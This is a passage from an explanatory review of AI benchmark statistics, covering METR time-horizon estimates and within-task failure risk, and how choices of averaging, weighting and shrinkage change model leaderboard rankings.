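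With the same spread, an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1 on typical tasks has an 80% success rate on a typical 30-minute task. Its average success rate over all 30-minute tasks is 58%, and the average reaches 80% only for tasks of about 4 minutes. The average is the right figure for someone who will give the agent an arbitrary task of a given length. The typical figure suits someone who can learn which tasks the agent handles well, because about half the tasks at the typical 80% horizon have a success rate of at least 80%.

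Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated both horizons from METR's data. Moss used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that jointly estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its human time plus a random amount. Increasing that random amount by one standard deviation raises the difficulty as much as making the task 4.7 times longer.

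The two 50% horizons agree in this model, and Moss describes the gap at 80% as roughly a factor of ten. For the two models below, the gap at 80% is more than a factor of twenty.

| 80% horizon | Moss, typical task | METR | Moss, average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 minutes | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and overstate what agents can do by about a factor of ten. In the comments, METR researchers replied that their method is closer to the average, because they fit a single curve to all attempts at all tasks and never calculate the typical difficulty for a given length. When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the fitted curve is shallower than the curves for individual tasks. In the example with a 2-hour horizon, a logistic curve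 that passes through 50% at 2 hours and 80% at 4 minutes has a β of 0.41, compared with 1 for each task. Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figure a typical-task horizon, but doubted that it matches the average exactly, because an average of logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve.

Errors in the human times may explain part of the remaining gap. Moss treated these times as exact, so a two-hour task estimated at 30 minutes would be treated as an unusually hard 30-minute task. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model, but kept tasks with estimated times separate and calculated horizons only for tasks with measured times. In this model, the 80% horizons of recent agents, averaged over difficulty, were about twice as long as METR's, rather than many times shorter.

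These errors are large. Barry's analysis for METR suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Because the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, correcting for the errors might lower the 50% horizons of the strongest agents by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The 80% horizons would probably rise by about 20%.

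### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

The shape of the success curve has also led to claims about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which its success rate is 50%, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. Later fits suggested that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. By February 2026 Ord had concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

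Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern. If an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the rest, its average success rate on 10-minute tasks is 72%, so 28% of its runs fail in the first ten minutes. Between 100 and 110 minutes, the average success rate falls only from 25.0% to 23.3%, so 7% of the remaining runs fail. The risk of failure is constant within every task, but it appears to drop by three quarters because hardly any runs on the harder tasks last 100 minutes, and the later figures come almost entirely from the easier ones.

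Zhao makes this precise with a formula in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

exp(−z · t^a),

where z is the difficulty of the task and a describes how risk changes within it. The risk is constant if a is 1, falls as the task goes on if a is below 1, and rises if a is above 1. Using known results from survival analysis, Zhao shows that some distribution of difficulties will produce METR's logistic curve for any value of a from β upwards. If β is below 1, a falling, a constant and a rising risk are therefore all compatible with the same curve.

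β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, so readers can check this from the published horizons alone. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Measuring the curve more accurately would not distinguish between the explanations, because they all predict exactly the same success rates.

### What repeated runs add

Comparing runs of the same task provides some of the missing information. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

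Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 AI models. About 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures) if every run were an independent draw at the success rate that the fitted curve gives for the task's length. The actual figure was 83%. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves out a lot of what determines whether a particular agent can do it.

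The same agreement limits how much the horizon shrinks when an agent must succeed every time. Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed. The task length at which pass^4 is 50% was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older data and 2.39 times shorter in the newer data. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be 5.3 times shorter with a β of 1 and about 16 times shorter with a β of 0.6. If an agent's attempts at any given task either all succeeded or all failed, the two horizons would be equal.

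Repeated runs also provide evidence in the dispute about risk. If risk is constant, two 30-minute runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one 60-minute run is to succeed, because both involve an hour of exposure. This is true at every level of difficulty, so it is also true of the average over tasks. In Zhao's formula, two runs of length t are as likely to both succeed as one run of length 2^(1/a) · t is to succeed. A tester can measure both curves and solve for a. For four runs the factor is 4^(1/a), which would be 4 if risk were constant. Merlet Echavarría's averages of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to an a of about 1.6, so by this reading the risk rises during a task.

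Zhao applied the two-run version to METR's public data, separately for each model, and repeated the analysis with many choices of tasks and weights. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval containing only falling risk. The table shows how many of the leading models had an interval containing only rising risk.

| Data used | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
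| Only pairs of runs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row guards against a false result that can arise when runs launched together share a fault, such as a server problem. Such runs agree more often than independent runs, which makes the risk appear to rise. The last row shows that most of the evidence in the newer data depends on tasks whose human times are estimates. Zhao doesn't treat the absence of results on the falling side as proof that declining risk doesn't occur.

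### Lengthening the same task

Even with repeated runs, this reasoning depends on what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*. The formula treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour, so it assumes the first hour is equally hard in both. If an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks, the second hour might be riskier than the first, or two-hour tasks might be harder from the start, perhaps because they come with longer instructions or larger files.

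METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations, because each task has only one length and the result records only whether the agent finished it. Zhao proves that whenever success falls with length, some model in which every short task is the beginning of a longer one fits the results exactly. The data could refute that assumption in special cases, for example if longer versions of a task had higher success rates. But if the early steps are harder in longer tasks, success still falls with length, so the model still fits even though its assumption is false.

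To test the assumption directly, Zhao used chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. The first half of each long problem was identical to a short problem. A model attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the shared steps. Each experiment used new problems.

| Experiment | Shared steps | Full length of the longer version | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps |
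|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | 24 | 48 | 15.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, more random sampling | 24 | 48 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, recommended sampling | 24 | 48 | 12.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, third experiment | 24 | 48 | 9.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to 48 steps. The prefix assumption failed in every experiment.

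Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In the third experiment, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, and asking for the remaining steps lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could be chance. A sentence telling the model where to stop appeared to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, so the total drop was 9.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

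Zhao could also examine the risk of error within individual runs, because a program checked every step. If that risk is constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Zhao squared the chance for each problem before averaging, so differences between problems could not create a false result. In the pilot, the average chance of finishing was 0.495 lower than the average square. The difference was negative in all the experiments, so on at least some problems, errors accumulated faster in the second half.

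Risk rose within these runs, but an analysis of finished tasks exaggerated the increase. In one comparison, that analysis gave an a of 7.45, while Zhao's analysis of the steps within each run gave 4.20, though Zhao does not consider the size of the gap reliable. The experiments tested two fairly small models on one kind of arithmetic, not agents working with software. It is still unknown whether METR's long tasks are harder from the first step. A benchmark designer could find out by building tasks of several lengths that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still on track at a fixed checkpoint.

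### Does human time measure difficulty evenly?

METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve that all the AI models share. In their fuller model, each task also has its own deviation from the curve. The success rate for a given task length is an average over those deviations, so the resulting horizons are explicitly of the average kind.

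The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat stretch are about equally hard for AI models, whatever their length. So moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on families of tasks left out of the fitting. Their estimates scored better than a version of METR's method under all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. The gains came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same curves, so the correction affects the history of the trend more than the latest figures.

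They recommend publishing two diagnostic charts alongside the horizons. One plots each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AI. Human time is a good guide to difficulty only if the points form a steep, narrow band. The other chart shows how success at several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, has changed with successive models. If the lines for two lengths run close together, as those for 4 and 15 minutes do, a change in the horizon from one to the other means little. Both charts will become more useful as benchmarks add longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly beyond a day of human work.

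### The case for the simple curve

Many uses of the horizon do not depend on its exact level. If averaging over tasks divides every agent's 80% horizon by the same number, each point on a logarithmic chart moves down by the same distance, so the ranking of the agents and the doubling time stay the same.

This requires agents to have similar slopes. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, while one with a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, so their ranking depends on the success rate chosen. However, in Barry's tests on held-out tasks for METR, curves with one common slope predicted results better than curves with a separate slope for each agent. Some of the estimated differences in slope are therefore probably noise, and with a common slope the 50% and 80% rankings are identical.

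The growth trend has held up in several reanalyses. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's figure of about 4. Under steady exponential growth, Moss's forecast for reaching an 80% horizon of one month was 20 months later for the average than for a typical task. Assuming accelerating growth made the forecast for the average 21 months earlier. Both kinds of growth fit METR's data about equally well. For long-range forecasts, the assumed trend can matter as much as the order of aggregation.

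Nguyen and Fithian found another reason the simple curve works. Their model scores each AI's ability without converting task difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its hours and minutes are wrong.

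Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), puts the usual margin of error for time horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The level does matter to a manager who wants to know how long a task an agent can complete with 80% reliability. In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly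 than they really do. Testing this would require data on individual contractors that METR has not published.

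## How often the choice of average changes a benchmark's ranking

To find out how often the choice of average changes a ranking, researchers recompute a real leaderboard with a different average and compare the two rankings. They usually report either Kendall's rank correlation (τ) or Spearman's, both of which are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's τ is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that the two rankings order differently. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the models' positions in the two rankings.

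Both depend on the number of models ranked. Swapping two neighbours lowers Kendall's τ to 0.974 on a leaderboard of 13 models (78 pairs), but to 0.667 on one of four (six pairs).

### Leaderboards that hardly moved

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that require looking up data with software tools. The overall score is the mean of nine measures, from the choice of tools to the quality of the final answer. Taking the median instead swapped only the models in eighth and ninth place, giving a τ of 0.974. Leaving out any one of the nine measures also gave a τ of at least 0.974. Replacing the language model that graded six of the measures caused two swaps, giving a τ of 0.949.

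The gaps between models changed more than their order did. The medians below come from the published scores.

| Model | Mean of nine measures | Median of nine measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.688 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.585 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.412 | 0.288 |

Changing the average shrinks GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.049 to 0.007. Qwen3.5-9B is last under both averages, but two perfect efficiency scores raise its mean. Cao and colleagues attribute those scores to the model calling very few tools or the wrong ones.

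*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used phone and watch data from 11,894 people to compare models on three tracks: predicting health and behaviour, filling gaps in the recordings, and forecasting the next day. Its main score is a geometric mean of errors relative to a baseline, with limits on extreme ratios. It tested three baselines and three sets of limits on each track, and the top three models stayed the same in all 27 variants.

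This result is partly automatic because the baseline cancels out of a geometric-mean ranking unless some ratios reach the limits. With the standard limits, no ratios did so on the prediction track, and fewer than 2% did on the others. A harder test replaced the metric for 13 yes-or-no outcomes with AUROC. The new ranking of the eight prediction models had a Spearman correlation of 0.929 with the old one, equivalent to three swaps between neighbours. The same three models remained in the top three.

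Schuetz and colleagues also report each model's average rank over the 32 predicted outcomes. XGBoost, a standard method that uses hand-designed features, is second on the geometric mean, with errors 12.3% below the baseline, compared with 8.1% for MultiRocket. MultiRocket is second on average rank, at 3.53 to XGBoost's 3.65. XGBoost's largest advantage is on the two demographic outcomes, where it cut the error by 47.1%, compared with 27.7% for MultiRocket, but ranks ignore the size of such a lead. The difference in average rank is well within the margins of error, so the two methods are nearly tied on that measure.

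In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, the rankings by total energy use and by geometric mean had a Spearman correlation of 0.985 to 0.995, although one of the seven benchmarks made up more than a quarter of the typical total. Models differ so much in energy use that changing the weights of the benchmarks rarely has much effect on the ranking. But in a list of 45 models, a correlation of 0.985 allows a typical model to move about two places. Ranking models by the number of tokens they generate, instead of by energy, had a larger effect than the choice of average and put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order.

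### Leaderboards that changed

Older studies of language-processing systems found more disagreement. *Better than Average* (Peyrard et al., 2021) re-evaluated 296 comparisons of systems, covering four tasks and 18 metrics. Researchers normally averaged each system's scores separately, but the paper also tested a paired method that compares the systems on each test item and counts wins. This method combines the wins using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength s and sets the chance that system A beats system B at s_A/(s_A + s_B). In about 30% of the comparisons, the choice between the mean, the median and this paired method changed which system came out best.

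Suppose system A scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 on five items, and system B scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A wins on four of the five items, but B has the higher mean, 0.62 to 0.54, and their medians are equal. The median protects against extreme scores, but it ignores which scores belong to the same item. In FinTrace, for example, Gemini 3 Flash beats DeepSeek V3.2 on six of the nine measures and has the higher mean, yet DeepSeek has the higher median.

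The 30% figure is consistent with the high correlations in FinTrace and OpenMHC. The top two systems are often nearly tied, so the winner can change while the rest of the ranking stays much the same. Switching to counting wins is also a bigger change than, for example, moving the limits on extreme ratios.

In *What Are the Best Systems?* (2022), Pierre Colombo and colleagues proposed ranking the systems on each task and then combining the rankings. They were concerned that an average of metrics on different scales depends mostly on the metric with the widest spread. The ideal combined ranking, the Kemeny consensus, disagrees with the task rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. It is slow to compute when there are many systems, so they approximated it with the Borda count, which gives a system one point for every other system it beats on each task. On more than 270,000 scores from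 real and synthetic benchmarks, the Borda count sometimes chose different top systems than the mean did.

Ranks have their own drawback: they depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three, which puts A ahead. If two weaker models join, and both beat A on the third task but never beat B, then B moves ahead with a Borda count of 7 to A's 6, even though neither A's nor B's results have changed.

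Some of the apparent sensitivity to the choice of metric comes from metrics on which the models score almost the same. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models classify 253 answers from Japanese companies to investors, on a five-step scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. They scored the results with five metrics. On average, two metrics put 28.0% of model pairs in opposite orders. Dropping two of the five metrics lowered this average to 19.3%.

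One of the two metrics counted an answer as correct if it was within one step of the right label. Always answering "weak commitment" would score 95% on this metric, based on the published class counts (Chang and colleagues report 91%). The other metric was accuracy on the model's worst class. There were two examples of strong refusal, so accuracy on that class could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Noise probably explains part of the remaining 19.3% too. In the main test, three of the four models had accuracies between 54% and 56%, and no two models differed statistically significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Changing the wording of the instructions reversed 47.4% of pairs on average, close to the 50% expected from random rankings. Chang and colleagues give no margins of error for these percentages and present them only as a description of their data.

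### A reversal inside a plain average

A linear average can also hide a reversal in ranking. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested 15 small open-weight models on 2,365 school science questions, once without worked examples and once with two in the prompt. Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points without examples but led by 16.6 with two. Averaging the two results gives Qwen a 6.4-point lead, so a reader who saw only the average would think Qwen was the better model and wouldn't know that the ranking depends on the prompt.

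No step here is nonlinear, so the order of averaging is not the cause. The +6.4 is correct for someone who uses the two kinds of prompt equally often, but anyone who always uses the same kind needs the separate figures.

Li and Ni looked for such reversals in 270 comparisons between models on four benchmarks. They called a comparison a reversal if a different model was significantly ahead in each setting, and stable if the same model was significantly ahead in both.

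| Result with the two settings kept apart | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both settings | 221 |
| Different winners | 16 |
| No significant winner in at least one setting | 33 |

Averaging the two settings gave a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversals. The 6% reversal rate may not apply to other models, because Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of the 16. On the science questions, its accuracy fell from 88.5% without examples to 67.7% with two. Most of that drop depended on formatting. Accuracy with two examples rose from about 67% to 89% when Li and Ni presented them as earlier turns in a conversation instead of placing them directly before the question.

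One possible rule is that testers should report each value of a setting separately if the reported result names that setting, as "two-shot accuracy" names the number of examples. They can average over variations the result doesn't name, such as the exact wording of the instructions or the order of the answer options.

### The cost of splitting the results

Splitting up results makes real differences harder to detect. In Li and Ni's simulations of models with a consistent ranking, analyzing the two settings separately identified the right winner in 89.5% of comparisons, while averaging them showed a significant difference in almost all. For near-ties, the rates were 4.5% for separate analysis and 33.3% for averaging. But in simulated reversals, averaging wrongly produced one overall winner 64.6% of the time. Separate analysis never did, and it detected 68.3% of the reversals.

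Estimates for a group are less precise when the group is small. OpenMHC's prediction test included 1,331 men and 343 women. The 95% interval for XGBoost's improvement over the baseline was about 5 points wide for men and 14 for women. WBM, a model pretrained on wearable data, had the fourth-best average rank overall but the worst among women, where its wide interval overlapped those of several other models.

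OpenMHC also reports each model's score in its worst group. As with group calibration errors, noise makes this score look worse than it should. If a model's true improvement is 10% in each of four groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest of the four estimates will average about 7%.

SureMap, which Mikhail Khodak and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces noise by borrowing information from other groups. The basic idea is *shrinkage*, which moves a group's score towards the overall average, and moves it further if the score is noisy:

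estimate = w × group score + (1 − w) × overall score, with w = T/(T + N),

where T is the variance of the true scores between groups and N is the variance of the noise in this group's score.

Suppose a model's overall accuracy is 80%, true group accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, and one group scores 60%. If that group has 25 test cases, the sampling noise in its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the weight w on the group's own score is 0.2 and its estimated accuracy is 76%. With 400 cases, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 64%.

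SureMap applies this idea to groups that share characteristics. An estimate for women over 60 can draw on results for all women and for everyone over 60, as well as the overall average. It can also use data from other organisations that tested the same model. SureMap decides how much to borrow from each source using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the average squared error of the results without knowing the true values. In experiments by Khodak and colleagues, SureMap was more accurate than several strong alternatives.

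Shrinkage lowers the average error over all groups, but it can hide a serious problem in one of them. If the model's accuracy really is 60% for the group with 25 cases, the estimate of 76% is 16 percentage points too high. A tester who suspects a problem in a small group should collect more data on that group.

### Weights based on the value of each item

Every average in these studies also needs weights. Haupt and colleagues argue that the weights should depend on what a benchmark leads developers to improve. In their model, a benchmark designer chooses the weights, and a developer then decides how much to spend on raising the score. For a benchmark with a single item, the model has five quantities:

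- v, the weight the designer gives the item
- w, the value to society of a one-point improvement on it
- x, how much the item improves in response to its weight
- s, the variance of the noise in the item's score
- r, the developer's aversion to risk.

The developer improves the item by x·v points, which is worth w·x·v to society. The effort costs ½·x·v², and the risk that noise will spoil the result costs a further ½·r·s·v². The designer maximises

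w·x·v − ½·x·v² − ½·r·s·v².

Setting the slope with respect to v to zero gives

v = w · x/(x + r·s).

If the score has no noise, the best weight equals the item's social value. Noise lowers it, and lowers it most for items that are hard to improve. For two items that are each worth 1, with r·s also equal to 1, the best weight is 0.8 if x is 4 and 0.2 if x is 0.25. (This treats the items separately. The full formula allows for training that improves several at once.)

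Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, ease of improvement and noise for questions from widely used benchmarks. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to automate or assist with. Only 6% of the weighted links between questions and work activities involved activities where workers wanted both automation and assistance. In one sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions scored lower on workers' preferences than at least one general-knowledge question. The commonsense test HellaSwag was noisier than MMLU, with scores that varied about three times as much between training seeds after an adjustment for difficulty.

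The ranking of mathematics depends on who was surveyed. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out scientists and students, who might value mathematics more. They estimated noise and ease of improvement using small models, and they did not calculate a final set of weights. The formula is therefore more useful as a list of what a designer should consider than as a replacement for equal weights.

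### How easily a developer could game each average

In their model, Haupt and colleagues treat a higher score as a real improvement, but a developer can also raise a score by training on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They repeated the calculation for every model on two leaderboards and took the median.

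| Method of combining tasks | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 13 tasks (54%) | 16 subjects (28%) |
| Median score | 12 tasks (50%) | |
| Pairwise majority | 12 tasks (50%) | |
| Mean win rate | 22 tasks (92%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |

Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it wins on more tasks. The mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats on each task, averaged over tasks. If there are no ties, it gives the same ranking as the Borda count.

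Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, the leader averages 80%, and a rival scores 60% on every task. If training on a task raises the rival's score there to 100%, it gains 40 points and needs 11 such tasks to take the lead. Now suppose models are ranked by win rate, and the leader beats 90% of the other models on average while the rival beats 50%. Coming first on a task raises the rival's win rate there by 50 points, so it needs 17 tasks. Scoring above the previous best on a task keeps raising the rival's mean score, but can't raise its win rate there any further. Under the median or pairwise majority, doing extremely well on about half the tasks is generally enough.

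Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This offers limited protection, since a developer can use an approximate solution. The counts apply only if every task takes the same effort to train on and training on one task does not affect the others. They measure only how hard it is to reach first place by training on the test. A different method may be harder to game in other ways. For example, an organisation that can submit many models might change a rival's win rate by adding entries, but it could not change the rival's mean score that way.

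### When the order can be ignored

If one model does better than another on every unit, it also has the better average under any positive weights, even if each unit's score is put through an increasing transformation before averaging. In FinTrace, Claude Opus 4.6 ties Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one of the nine measures and beats it on the other eight, so it stays ahead under any such average. The rule does not apply to pooled AUROC, which is not an average of separate unit scores.

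When each model leads on some units, whether the choice of average changes their ranking depends partly on the gap between their scores. If pooling raises every model's RMSE by at most 2% over its per-unit average, any two models whose averages differ by more than 2% keep their ranking. Readers who have only the overall scores should be cautious about any lead smaller than the shift that a different order of aggregation could plausibly cause.
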